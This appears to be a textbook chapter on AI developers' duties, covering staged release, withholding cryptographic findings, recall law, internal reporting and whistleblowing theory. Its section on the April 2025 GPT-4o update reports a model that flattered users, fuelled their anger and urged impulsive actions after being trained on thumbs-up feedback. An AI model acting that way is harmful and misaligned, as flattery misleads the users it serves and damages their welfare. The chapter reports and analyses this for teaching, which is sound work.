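By November Anthropic was offering one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model in September, releasing it broadly but at first limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This approach gives the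 public most of the benefit, but its safety depends on safeguards that users can try to get around. In April the public had no access to any version of Mythos Preview, so they had no safeguards to attack.

### Restricting a dangerous finding without concealing it

A model may also produce knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Restricting such a finding means limiting who gets the details that would help an attacker, while telling the people at risk about the danger and how to respond. This differs from concealing the finding, which prevents people who could act on the danger from learning about it.

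In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Both companies told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports.

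In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They urged everyone to adopt those standards, and brought forward their own adoption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

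This is restriction rather than concealment, because the public learned of the danger and of a remedy. The restriction is severe, however, since the companies did not name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither they nor the government disclosed whether the weaknesses break a standard or only make it somewhat easier to attack. Alarming speculation followed, including rumours that banks would be exposed within days. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems down. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

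The best reason not to name an algorithm is that attackers would then know where to look. Attackers with strong AI models might need little more than that hint. But defenders need the name to decide which systems to replace first. The case for secrecy also weakens as outsiders work out which algorithm it is. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, has inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves.

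It also matters whom the companies told. The ACM's code requires professionals to report major risks to "appropriate parties". The NSA fits that description imperfectly because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, so it can gain from a weakness that stays unfixed. If the companies had told only the NSA, and the agency had kept quiet, everyone else would have remained exposed without knowing it. The public announcements removed much of that danger. A date or condition for publishing the details would have reduced it further, but the joint statement contains neither.

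Anthropic had been much more open when less was at stake. In July it publicly described two attacks, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

Limiting what researchers publish is different from limiting what they may investigate. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), but argues that slowing research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. She is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The US government may disagree with her. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed security clearances and a "first look"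 at findings for any work that continues. If Goldwasser is right about adversaries, a long halt would leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts and withdrew it within days. The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

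OpenAI traced the fault to training. It had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests of a new version of ChatGPT looked good, and people in a small trial liked it. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version felt off, and three employees recalled that the team opened an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI accepts that some expert testers found the behaviour "slightly off", but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged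 sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, testers had doubts and the company gave more weight to the trial.

The trial could not have settled those doubts, because people tend to enjoy flattery and a flattering model would have done well even if it harmed them. The testers had only a suspicion, but that was enough to justify a short delay to test for sycophancy. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

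OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version was flawed too. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that "the last couple of" updates, including this one, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and the April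 update, which lasted a few days, cannot account for most of them. They are still a good reason to test an old version for the same fault before returning to it.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and sycophancy, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the trial figures look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer some users optional early access, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but this is only partial evidence that testers' impressions now carry more weight, because measured tests had also counted against it.

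### What people lose when a company withdraws a system

Few people had come to depend on a three-day-old update, but many had used GPT-4o itself for more than a year. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, the company restored the model for paying users.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of the protest posts. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, wrote that losing it without notice was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what kinds of loss people felt but not how common each kind was. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts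 from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for users.

GPT-5 was also safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. Restoring GPT-4o therefore gave users back something they valued but exposed some of them to more danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards users' attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model that is good at emotional connection can lead people to oppose its removal. If that is right, a company can't take users' protests as evidence that a model is safe, but their distress is still a harm that the company should try to reduce.

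On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If that is a share of the 800 million weekly users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention, it is about 800,000 people. Some of them tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Such copies can reproduce a model's manner without the company's monitoring.

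Two weeks' notice is short by the standard of ACM's principle 3.6 on retiring systems, particularly as OpenAI cited low use and better alternatives, not an emergency. OpenAI also said in the notice that nothing would change "at this time" for developers who built products on its models. But according to Wu, four days after the retirement it removed those developers' access to the latest version of GPT-4o, leaving them with a version from November 2024.

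How much notice a company gives before withdrawing a function should depend on the danger. With the dosing error, each day of notice would mean another day of double doses, so the company should switch off dosing advice at once. It still has a duty to help a parent who opens the chatbot at midnight with a feverish child, and it would take only minutes to write a message that explains why the function is off and gives the number of a medical helpline.

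### Corrective action and recall in law

OpenAI withdrew the update and later the model voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act will require some companies to act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk AI system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use the system.

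The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than everyday English does, to mean only stopping further supply. "Recall" means getting a system back from those who have it, or disabling it for them. A company that hosts its chatbot can do both by switching it off, but one that sold copies may struggle to recall them, even though it can easily stop selling them.

Article 20 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The medicine chatbot could well count as a medical device, in which case the EU's medical device rules already oblige its maker to correct, withdraw or recall it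 if it does not comply.

Article 20 applies only to high-risk systems that breach the Act, so danger alone is not enough. It would probably not have covered the flattering update, since GPT-4o was a general-purpose model in an ordinary chatbot. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary. The Commission must first learn of the problem, whereas Article 20 requires the company to act without waiting for officials.

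US product liability law requires less. Many state courts look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under it, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product with reasonable care only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller has volunteered to carry one out. The reasoning is that a general duty could force sellers to recall old products whenever they designed safer ones, and that regulators are better placed than juries to weigh the cost. The odd result is that, without such a directive, a company can be liable for recalling a product carelessly but not for failing to recall it at all.

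Although this duty is narrow, a company can still be liable for a product that was already defective when sold, and it may have a separate duty to warn customers afterwards. Some regulators can also order recalls. A federal safety agency has this power over carmakers, for instance, and in November 2023 the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. No US agency has comparable powers over chatbots in general.

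Courts developed these rules for goods that leave the seller's control. A hosted chatbot stays under the company's control, so a company that keeps it running after learning of the dosing error is arguably still supplying a defective product, rather than just failing to recall one it supplied earlier. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, so a family might have to sue for negligence instead.

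## Raising a danger inside the company, refusing to take part and resigning

A company can withhold, restrict or withdraw a dangerous system only if someone with the authority to do so learns about the danger. The tester of the medicine chatbot therefore has to report the danger to the manager who set the launch date, in a form he can act on, and then decide what to do if the manager doesn't act.

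### How to report a danger internally

The codes require engineers to report dangers but give little advice on how to do it. IEEE's ethics committee gave more in the 1990s, when it issued guidelines for engineers who dissent on ethical grounds and opened an ethics hotline. A backlash among IEEE's leaders ended the hotline in 1997, after about a year, according to the Online Ethics Center. IEEE later removed the guidelines from its website, according to *Responsible Dissent* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016). Teaching materials such as *Ethical Dissent*, on ComputingCases.org, still include them. Cases from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review add some practical detail.

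The tester should tell her manager at once and then put the danger in writing. In Case 07-10, about a barn that might collapse under snow, the Board wanted the engineer to confirm in writing his conversation with a town official, according to NSPE. The tester's written report should open with the harm, described in nontechnical language, because many engineers work for managers without technical training, as Schwartz points out. For example, she could write that the chatbot may give a baby who weighs 22 pounds the dose for a child who weighs 22 kilograms.

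The IEEE guidelines call for a clear technical foundation, and *Ethical Dissent* adds that an engineer usually can't prove her point with mathematical certainty. The tester should attach the conversations she ran, including those that went right, and explain how to repeat them. She should also list what she hasn't tested, such as weights in stones. If the manager's staff find a gap she left out, he may doubt the rest of her evidence. The guidelines also recommend keeping the argument impersonal, since people who feel accused tend to defend themselves.

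A proposed remedy gives the manager something to decide. The tester might ask him to choose between launching on Monday with dosing advice switched off and waiting three weeks for the full product. But she should report the danger even if she has no remedy, because someone else may know how to fix it.

If the manager does nothing, the engineer should go to the next level. The guidelines recommend starting early, because a company finds it hard to back away from a launch it has announced, and at the lowest level that can solve the problem. The Online Ethics Center's *Strategies for Communicating Ethics for Engineers* (2021) suggests that before going over her manager's head, an engineer can ask him to bring in someone more senior. He may take this as a threat, but he will know that she is serious.

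The tester should keep dated records from the start, writing her notes the same day and recording who made each decision and what they knew. *Ethical Dissent* describes Margaret Goodearl, who objected to the way Hughes Aircraft tested its chips. She complained to a contact in the personnel department, who passed the complaint straight to Goodearl's supervisor. Her notebook later became crucial evidence in court, but whether she had reconstructed parts of it became an issue. The tester also has to be careful where she keeps her records. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that Google accused Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, of breaking its code of conduct after she saved work emails to a personal account.

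### The email at Uber before the Tempe crash

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the head of the unit, its vice-president for software and five other executives and lawyers. He warned that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the technology or the backup driver, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Five days later one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

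Miller's email had most of what makes a report usable. As evidence, he wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February (quoted in Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He also described a car in Pittsburgh that had swerved onto a sidewalk, an incident that was "essentially ignored" for days until he raised it with other managers, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. For comparison, he wrote that similar behaviour at Waymo, where he had worked before, might have grounded the whole fleet for weeks (quoted by road.cc).

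Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) lists the manager's proposed remedies: put two people in every car, let everyone from developers to drivers ground the fleet, and shrink the fleet. He suspected Uber could shrink it by 85 per cent without slowing development. Earlier, after a near-collision in November 2017, he had written a report and asked for an investigation, and was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time".

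Miller left Uber three days after sending the email. Colleagues told The Information that nobody had answered it, according to Futurism's *Whistleblower*. Road.cc also says he got no direct reply, but that he reportedly heard the company would review the situation. Both accounts may be true, and neither suggests that Uber changed anything before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the crash was the backup driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. A second person might well have saved her, though under the old arrangement that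 person also had to attend to a laptop.

The software also could not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Miller's advice was useful whether or not he knew about that fault, because a second person in each car and a smaller fleet reduce the danger from undiscovered faults. His proposals were evidently feasible, since Uber put two people in each car and let any employee ask for testing to stop when it resumed road tests in December 2018. Corbett reports that, according to Uber, its internal safety review included the information in Miller's email.

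Miller had no suitable person to report to. The unit had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of road tests, and the head of operations, who ran the testing, also had the duties of a safety manager. When an email goes to seven people, each can also assume that another will deal with it. A developer in Miller's position should probably ask one named person for a decision by a set date.

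The case is weaker evidence of how often such warnings are right. Newspapers wrote about Miller's email because someone died, and reporters seldom hear about warnings that aren't followed by an accident.

### Google's reviews of Bard

Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 shows how a warning can change before it reaches the people who decide. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" in response to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT the previous November. Google asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. In February a third employee posted a note, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that said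 "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." The comments on planes and diving were more useful to a manager, who could repeat those tests and block those topics.

Two members of the Responsible Innovation group, which Jen Gennai directed, also submitted a formal risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, people familiar with the process told The New York Times.

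Gennai gave a different account. She said reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and added more risks to it. She then passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on what she called "a limited experimental launch", with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had limited the release because of these internal debates.

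The accounts conflict on whether Gennai softened the risks, but her explanation suggests why the recommendation might have been removed. If it was, senior leaders could not have learned from a list of risks alone that two specialists who had studied the product thought it wasn't ready. A head of review who disagrees with her staff can add her opinion beside theirs, which would also keep the technical recommendation separate from the business decision, as in the Board's Case 96-4.

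It is harder to judge whether Google should have launched Bard. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots, and neither newspaper's report identifies anyone hurt by Bard's advice on planes or diving. There is better evidence that reviewers were under pressure to approve the launch. The Times reviewed a recording in which Gennai told her staff how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had put the launch to a council of research and safety executives: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

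### Reporting channels at the AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies now have ways to report a danger without going through their managers. In April 2024 OpenAI opened an Integrity Line that employees can use anonymously at any hour. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

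OpenAI's 2024 policy treated alleged misconduct separately from concerns about business or policy decisions. The promise to take certain reports to the audit committee appears under misconduct, but a plan to launch a dangerous but lawful product could easily count as a business decision. A newer version has a separate process for "AI Safety Concerns", which suits such a case better.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, anonymous reports go through an outside provider to the officer responsible for that policy. AIWI notes that the channel's rules do not cover other misconduct, for which Anthropic has separate policies that it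 had not published. What employees can report through the channel therefore depends on what the company has promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training, so an employee who thought after that date that it should pause presumably had no breach to report.

Google discloses less about its process. It told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

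California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except where an employee accuses them. The board should therefore learn of such dangers even if the company's own policy doesn't require it. But the channel would not help with the dosing error, which falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A quarterly summary could also arrive long after a Monday launch.

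Anonymity has limits too. If only three people tested the chatbot's dosing, the manager can guess who complained. AIWI warns that company policies usually give employees no rights they can enforce in court. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal reporters bring over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than reporting outside the company, since most people probably report internally first. Even when a channel works, leaders may disagree with a report. Leaders at OpenAI overruled staff who wanted to alert the police to a user who later carried out the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

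### When internal reporting is exhausted

NSPE's *Whistleblowing* describes Case 88-6, in which the NSPE Board of Ethical Review considered how long an engineer should keep raising a danger internally. A city engineer was responsible for a sewage plant that also took waste from food factories. She told the city administrator that the plant could not cope if heavy rain came during the canning season, and she suggested solutions. He answered that "we will face the problem when it comes". After she spoke privately to city council members, he ordered her to discuss the matter only with him. When she raised it with city officials again, he transferred her responsibility for the plant to a technician, put her on probation and threatened to dismiss her.

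She stayed in her post and secretly advised the technician. That winter, storms filled the waste ponds until the city had to release water into the river or let the ponds overflow into it. State law required a report to the state's water pollution authority.

The Board decided that she had not done enough. She should have gone to the "proper authorities", which probably meant state officials, once she was "reasonably certain that no action would be taken" by the administrator or the council and judged that a danger to the public was probable. The Board found it difficult to say exactly when she reached that point, but the first condition was surely met by the time the administrator took the plant away from her for raising the problem. The Board also rejected the idea that she had withdrawn from the project by giving up responsibility for the plant, and wrote that her inaction appeared to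 make her an "accessory".

She had bypassed her superior, but had told only other officials of the same city. By the same reasoning, a developer who tells her company's board of directors has reported to the highest level inside the company but not to an outside authority.

The duty is weaker when the danger is smaller. In Case 82-5, an engineer objected to a subcontractor's poor plans and excessive costs. The Board held that he had a right, but not a duty, to go further, because nobody's safety was at stake. In Case 10-5, according to NSPE, an engineer noticed possible hazards on a neighbouring building site, and the Board thought it enough to tell his superiors, assuming the hazards were not imminent. But in Case 00-5, log trucks kept crossing a rotten bridge with a five-ton limit, and the Board wanted the engineer to press his supervisor immediately and, if that failed, to contact state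 and federal officials.

A manager can keep an engineer from ever being "reasonably certain" by promising to look into the matter. In the barn case, the Board advised the engineer to wait a reasonable time, then write again and name a date after which he would go to higher officials. The tester could similarly ask on Thursday for a written decision by noon on Friday, and treat silence as a refusal. If the manager commits to switching off dosing advice and does so, the tester has no need to go further.

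Case 88-6 supports a stricter judgment of the city engineer than of most AI developers. She was a public servant, which the Board thought made her duty particularly clear, and an agency existed to receive such reports. A developer with no obvious regulator can be excused for taking longer to find the right one, but not for giving up.

### Refusing, moving and resigning

A developer whose warnings fail can still withhold her own work. She can refuse a task, such as marking the dosing tests as passed, and carry on with the rest of her job. She can also ask to move to another project in the company, or resign.

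In Case 65-12 the Board held that engineers who believed some machinery was unsafe were justified in refusing to help produce it, even though they would probably lose their jobs. Refusal suits the tester because she can withhold her approval and still be close enough to see whether anyone fixes the fault. Reassignment makes more sense for someone who objects to a product's purpose, such as a developer who dislikes companion chatbots but has found no hidden fault in one. If the tester moved to another project, her successor might never think to try pounds, so she would have to hand over her findings in writing first.

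Resigning is a greater sacrifice than raising a danger internally or refusing to take part, and some people think it ends a developer's duty to the public. The best argument for this view is that the duty rests on developers' knowledge and power, and someone who resigns can no longer correct the system or stop its launch. She also no longer contributes to any harm. On this view, she has sacrificed a great deal to avoid taking part, and the people who remain are responsible for what follows.

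Resigning does not remove the danger, and the company loses someone who was willing to object. Miller left Uber on 16 March 2018, and one of its self-driving cars hit Herzberg two days later. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a university professor and part-time researcher at Google, resigned in February 2023, partly over what he called "research censorship". He thought companies were releasing large AI models prematurely, and Google released Bard the next month.

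The view is also flawed because a person can't normally escape a duty by making herself unable to carry it out, and a developer who resigns still knows about the fault. NSPE's rule on substandard plans also suggests that withdrawing from a project isn't enough, because it requires the engineer to notify the authorities as well.

Staying can also be wrong if every task available to a developer makes a dangerous system more capable. The company may also cite her presence as a sign that its safety staff are content. She then has good reason to leave, but resigning protects the public only through the information she passes on. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was useful to outsiders mainly because he published his reasons.

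A developer who decides to resign should first give a named senior person a dated account of the unresolved danger, and tell whoever takes over her work. Once she leaves, her knowledge goes out of date quickly, since the company may change the model within weeks. If she still reasonably believes that a serious danger remains and that nobody inside will act, she has the same reason to tell an outside authority as before she left.

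## Reporting outside the company and protection from retaliation

Suppose the company launches the medicine chatbot on Monday with the dosing error still in it. The tester has warned her manager and his superiors in writing, and none of them has acted. She can now tell an outsider, which might stop the harm. But she might also lose her job, hurt colleagues who did nothing wrong and reveal things she promised to keep secret. Philosophers disagree about when she may report outside the company and when she must, and the law protects only some of the people who do.

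### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known answer. He assumes that employees owe their company some loyalty and that an external report can damage it, so the report needs a justification. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, lists his conditions. Three of them make external reporting permissible:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
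2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior, made her objection clear, and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
3. She has tried the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to others and to herself makes reasonable.

Two more make it obligatory:

4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat. In the version given in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility*, this evidence must be documented.
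5. She can reasonably expect that exposing the danger will avert the harm, and that the cost of doing so will be reasonable.

The tester probably meets all five conditions. A double dose can seriously hurt a child, her managers have ignored her, and anyone can repeat her test by typing a weight in pounds. A medicines regulator could press the company to correct the fault within days.

Oddly, an employee who meets only De George's first three conditions may accuse her company in public even if she has no evidence that would convince anyone else. The first condition reduces this problem somewhat by requiring that the harm be real, but an employee without good evidence is often wrong about that. It would be safer to require a reasonable belief that the harm is real before she may report at all. The fourth condition could then cover the stronger, documented evidence that makes reporting a duty.

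### Davis's objections and his rival theory

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) calls De George's account the standard theory and raises three objections to it, arguing that it conflicts with what is known about whistleblowers.

On the standard theory, as Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* summarises it, people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little harm to themselves. But whistleblowers often lose their jobs, their friends and sometimes their careers. A duty with that limit would hardly ever apply to them, yet many of them feel that they had no choice.

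Davis's second objection is that some whistleblowers reveal a wrong that does no serious harm of the kind De George has in mind, such as a fraud on a large government budget. The third is that whistleblowers usually fail to prevent harm. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued against launching Challenger, testified to the Presidential Commission after seven astronauts had died. His testimony could not save them, so on a strict reading of the fifth condition he had no duty to speak.

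Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when all of the following are true:

- her information comes from her work for an organisation that she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks;
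- both beliefs are justified, and both are true.

On this theory, an engineer's duty to report depends on whether reporting would end her part in the wrong, not on whether it would prevent the wrong. Boisjoly therefore had a duty to testify if his silence would have helped Morton Thiokol give the public a misleading account of the launch decision. It is also less puzzling that the duty could require great personal sacrifice, because people generally accept that someone may have to give up a lot to stop wronging others, while a bystander may refuse to give up as much to help.

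A defender of De George can answer most of this. The fifth condition requires that the whistleblower's sacrifice be reasonable, and a large sacrifice can be reasonable if many lives are at stake. The condition also depends on how likely success looked beforehand, so someone who had a good chance isn't excused because many other whistleblowers fail. And Boisjoly's testimony could still prevent harm, since NASA intended to fly the shuttle again. The objection about missing harm is harder to answer, but it matters less here because the public-welfare duty mostly concerns dangers to people.

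### Shane Jones's letter under both theories

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. It ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes from a prompt as innocent as "car accident", and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He reported this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When OpenAI didn't reply, he posted an open letter to its board on LinkedIn, then removed it because Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

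Jones wrote to US senators in January 2024. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to take the product off the market until it had better safeguards, and to stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. The company blocked several of the prompts he had complained about within days of the first press reports about the letter.

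Under De George's theory, whether Jones had a duty to write to the FTC depends mostly on whether the harm was serious. If pictures like these could seriously harm the children who were free to use the app, he had that duty, because he met the other conditions fairly well. He had reported the problem repeatedly for three months, anyone could reproduce his evidence, and the FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about a product. If the pictures were merely offensive, the first condition was not met and he was not even permitted to write. That seems too strict for a polite letter to a public agency about a product on sale to the public.

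On Davis's theory, Jones had no duty of this kind, however serious the harm, because he did not work on Copilot Designer and so his work did not contribute to the wrong. He was closer to a bystander who noticed it. Davis accepts that a bystander can have ordinary duties, such as rescuing a drowning child, but these are weaker, and a threat of dismissal more easily outweighs them.

The conclusions of the two theories reverse for an engineer who built Copilot Designer's safety filter. Suppose she knew that the filter let such pictures through, that selling the product this way was seriously wrong, and that the FTC would ignore her letter. De George would permit her to write but not require it, because writing would probably prevent nothing. Davis would require it, because her filter helps the company present the product as safe. Resigning would not end that duty, since the company could keep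 using her filter.

Neither theory covers both people well. The argument from knowledge and power gives Jones some duty even though he built nothing, and it is also the best support for the public-welfare duty of developers outside the professional societies. Davis is more convincing about the engineer. Even when success is too unlikely to justify sacrificing a career, that is a poor reason not to send a confidential letter. It is probably best to treat each theory as describing one source of the duty, and to expect more of a developer who both contributed to the danger and could prevent it.

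Under Davis's last condition, an engineer whose belief was reasonable but false had no duty to report, although she could not have known that at the time. The condition doesn't help someone decide whether to report, because she can act only on the beliefs she has good reason to hold.

### Personal conscience and careless reports

De George and Davis both look for a point at which reporting becomes a duty. In Case 82-5, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review declined to set one for cases where only money is at stake. An engineer at a large defence company had documented subcontractors' excessive costs and delays, but his employer rejected his reports. The Board decided that he had a right, but not a duty, to keep pressing his concerns as "a matter of personal conscience". It thought that dismissing the case because nobody's safety was at stake would take too narrow a view of an engineer's ethical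 duties. It also warned that an engineer who blows the whistle may lose his job.

The ACM code's warning about capricious or misguided reports concerns how carefully a person prepared the report, whereas the Board considered its subject. A developer who thinks that companion chatbots make people lonely, but has found no hidden danger in one, may speak publicly as a matter of conscience under the Board's reasoning. ACM's warning still applies to her. If she tells a newspaper that a chatbot drives its users to despair, with only three angry reviews as evidence, she may frighten people away from something that helps them and make the next warning easier to dismiss.

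When life is in danger, the NSPE code requires external reporting, while the ACM code still describes it only as something that "may be necessary". An ACM member who found the dosing error and kept quiet could say that she had weighed the matter and decided against reporting it, but that would be a weak defence because she can reproduce a double dose in seconds.

In a later case, the Board asked for an external report even though the engineer had already told a public body. His drone was inspecting a bridge for a state transport department when it recorded a gunfight between a police officer and a motorist. He gave the recording to the department, which said it would not pass it on unless the authorities asked. The Board thought that he had met his obligations but should also tell the police that the recording existed, and tell the department that he was doing so. A developer can likewise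 tell her company which authority she has contacted, unless she fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This makes it harder for anyone to accuse her of acting in secret.

### Choosing whom to tell

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) describes going to the media as the form of whistleblowing that raises the most ethical questions. A developer can also go to a regulator, a legislator or an outside safety group, and these differ in what they can do with her information.

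A regulator is usually the best choice if one has authority over the product. Its staff can demand documents, order changes and often keep a whistleblower's name and the company's secrets confidential. The tester should therefore start with the medicines regulator. Jones's choice was harder because no US agency supervises image generators. The FTC was a reasonable choice, but according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), it has no comprehensive programme to protect or reward people who report to it. The bill, introduced on 9 October 2026, would protect current and former employees who tell the FTC about breaches of consumer protection or antitrust law. It would have helped Jones only if Microsoft had broken one of those laws.

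Legislators can act on dangers that break no law, since they can change the law. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules in September 2026 after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could escape human control. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic that month with a warning about the race to build more powerful AI, was invited to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the Council's Speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the city considered a package of AI bills. Hearings suit general warnings about an industry, but they are too slow for a dosing error, because children would keep getting double doses in the meantime.

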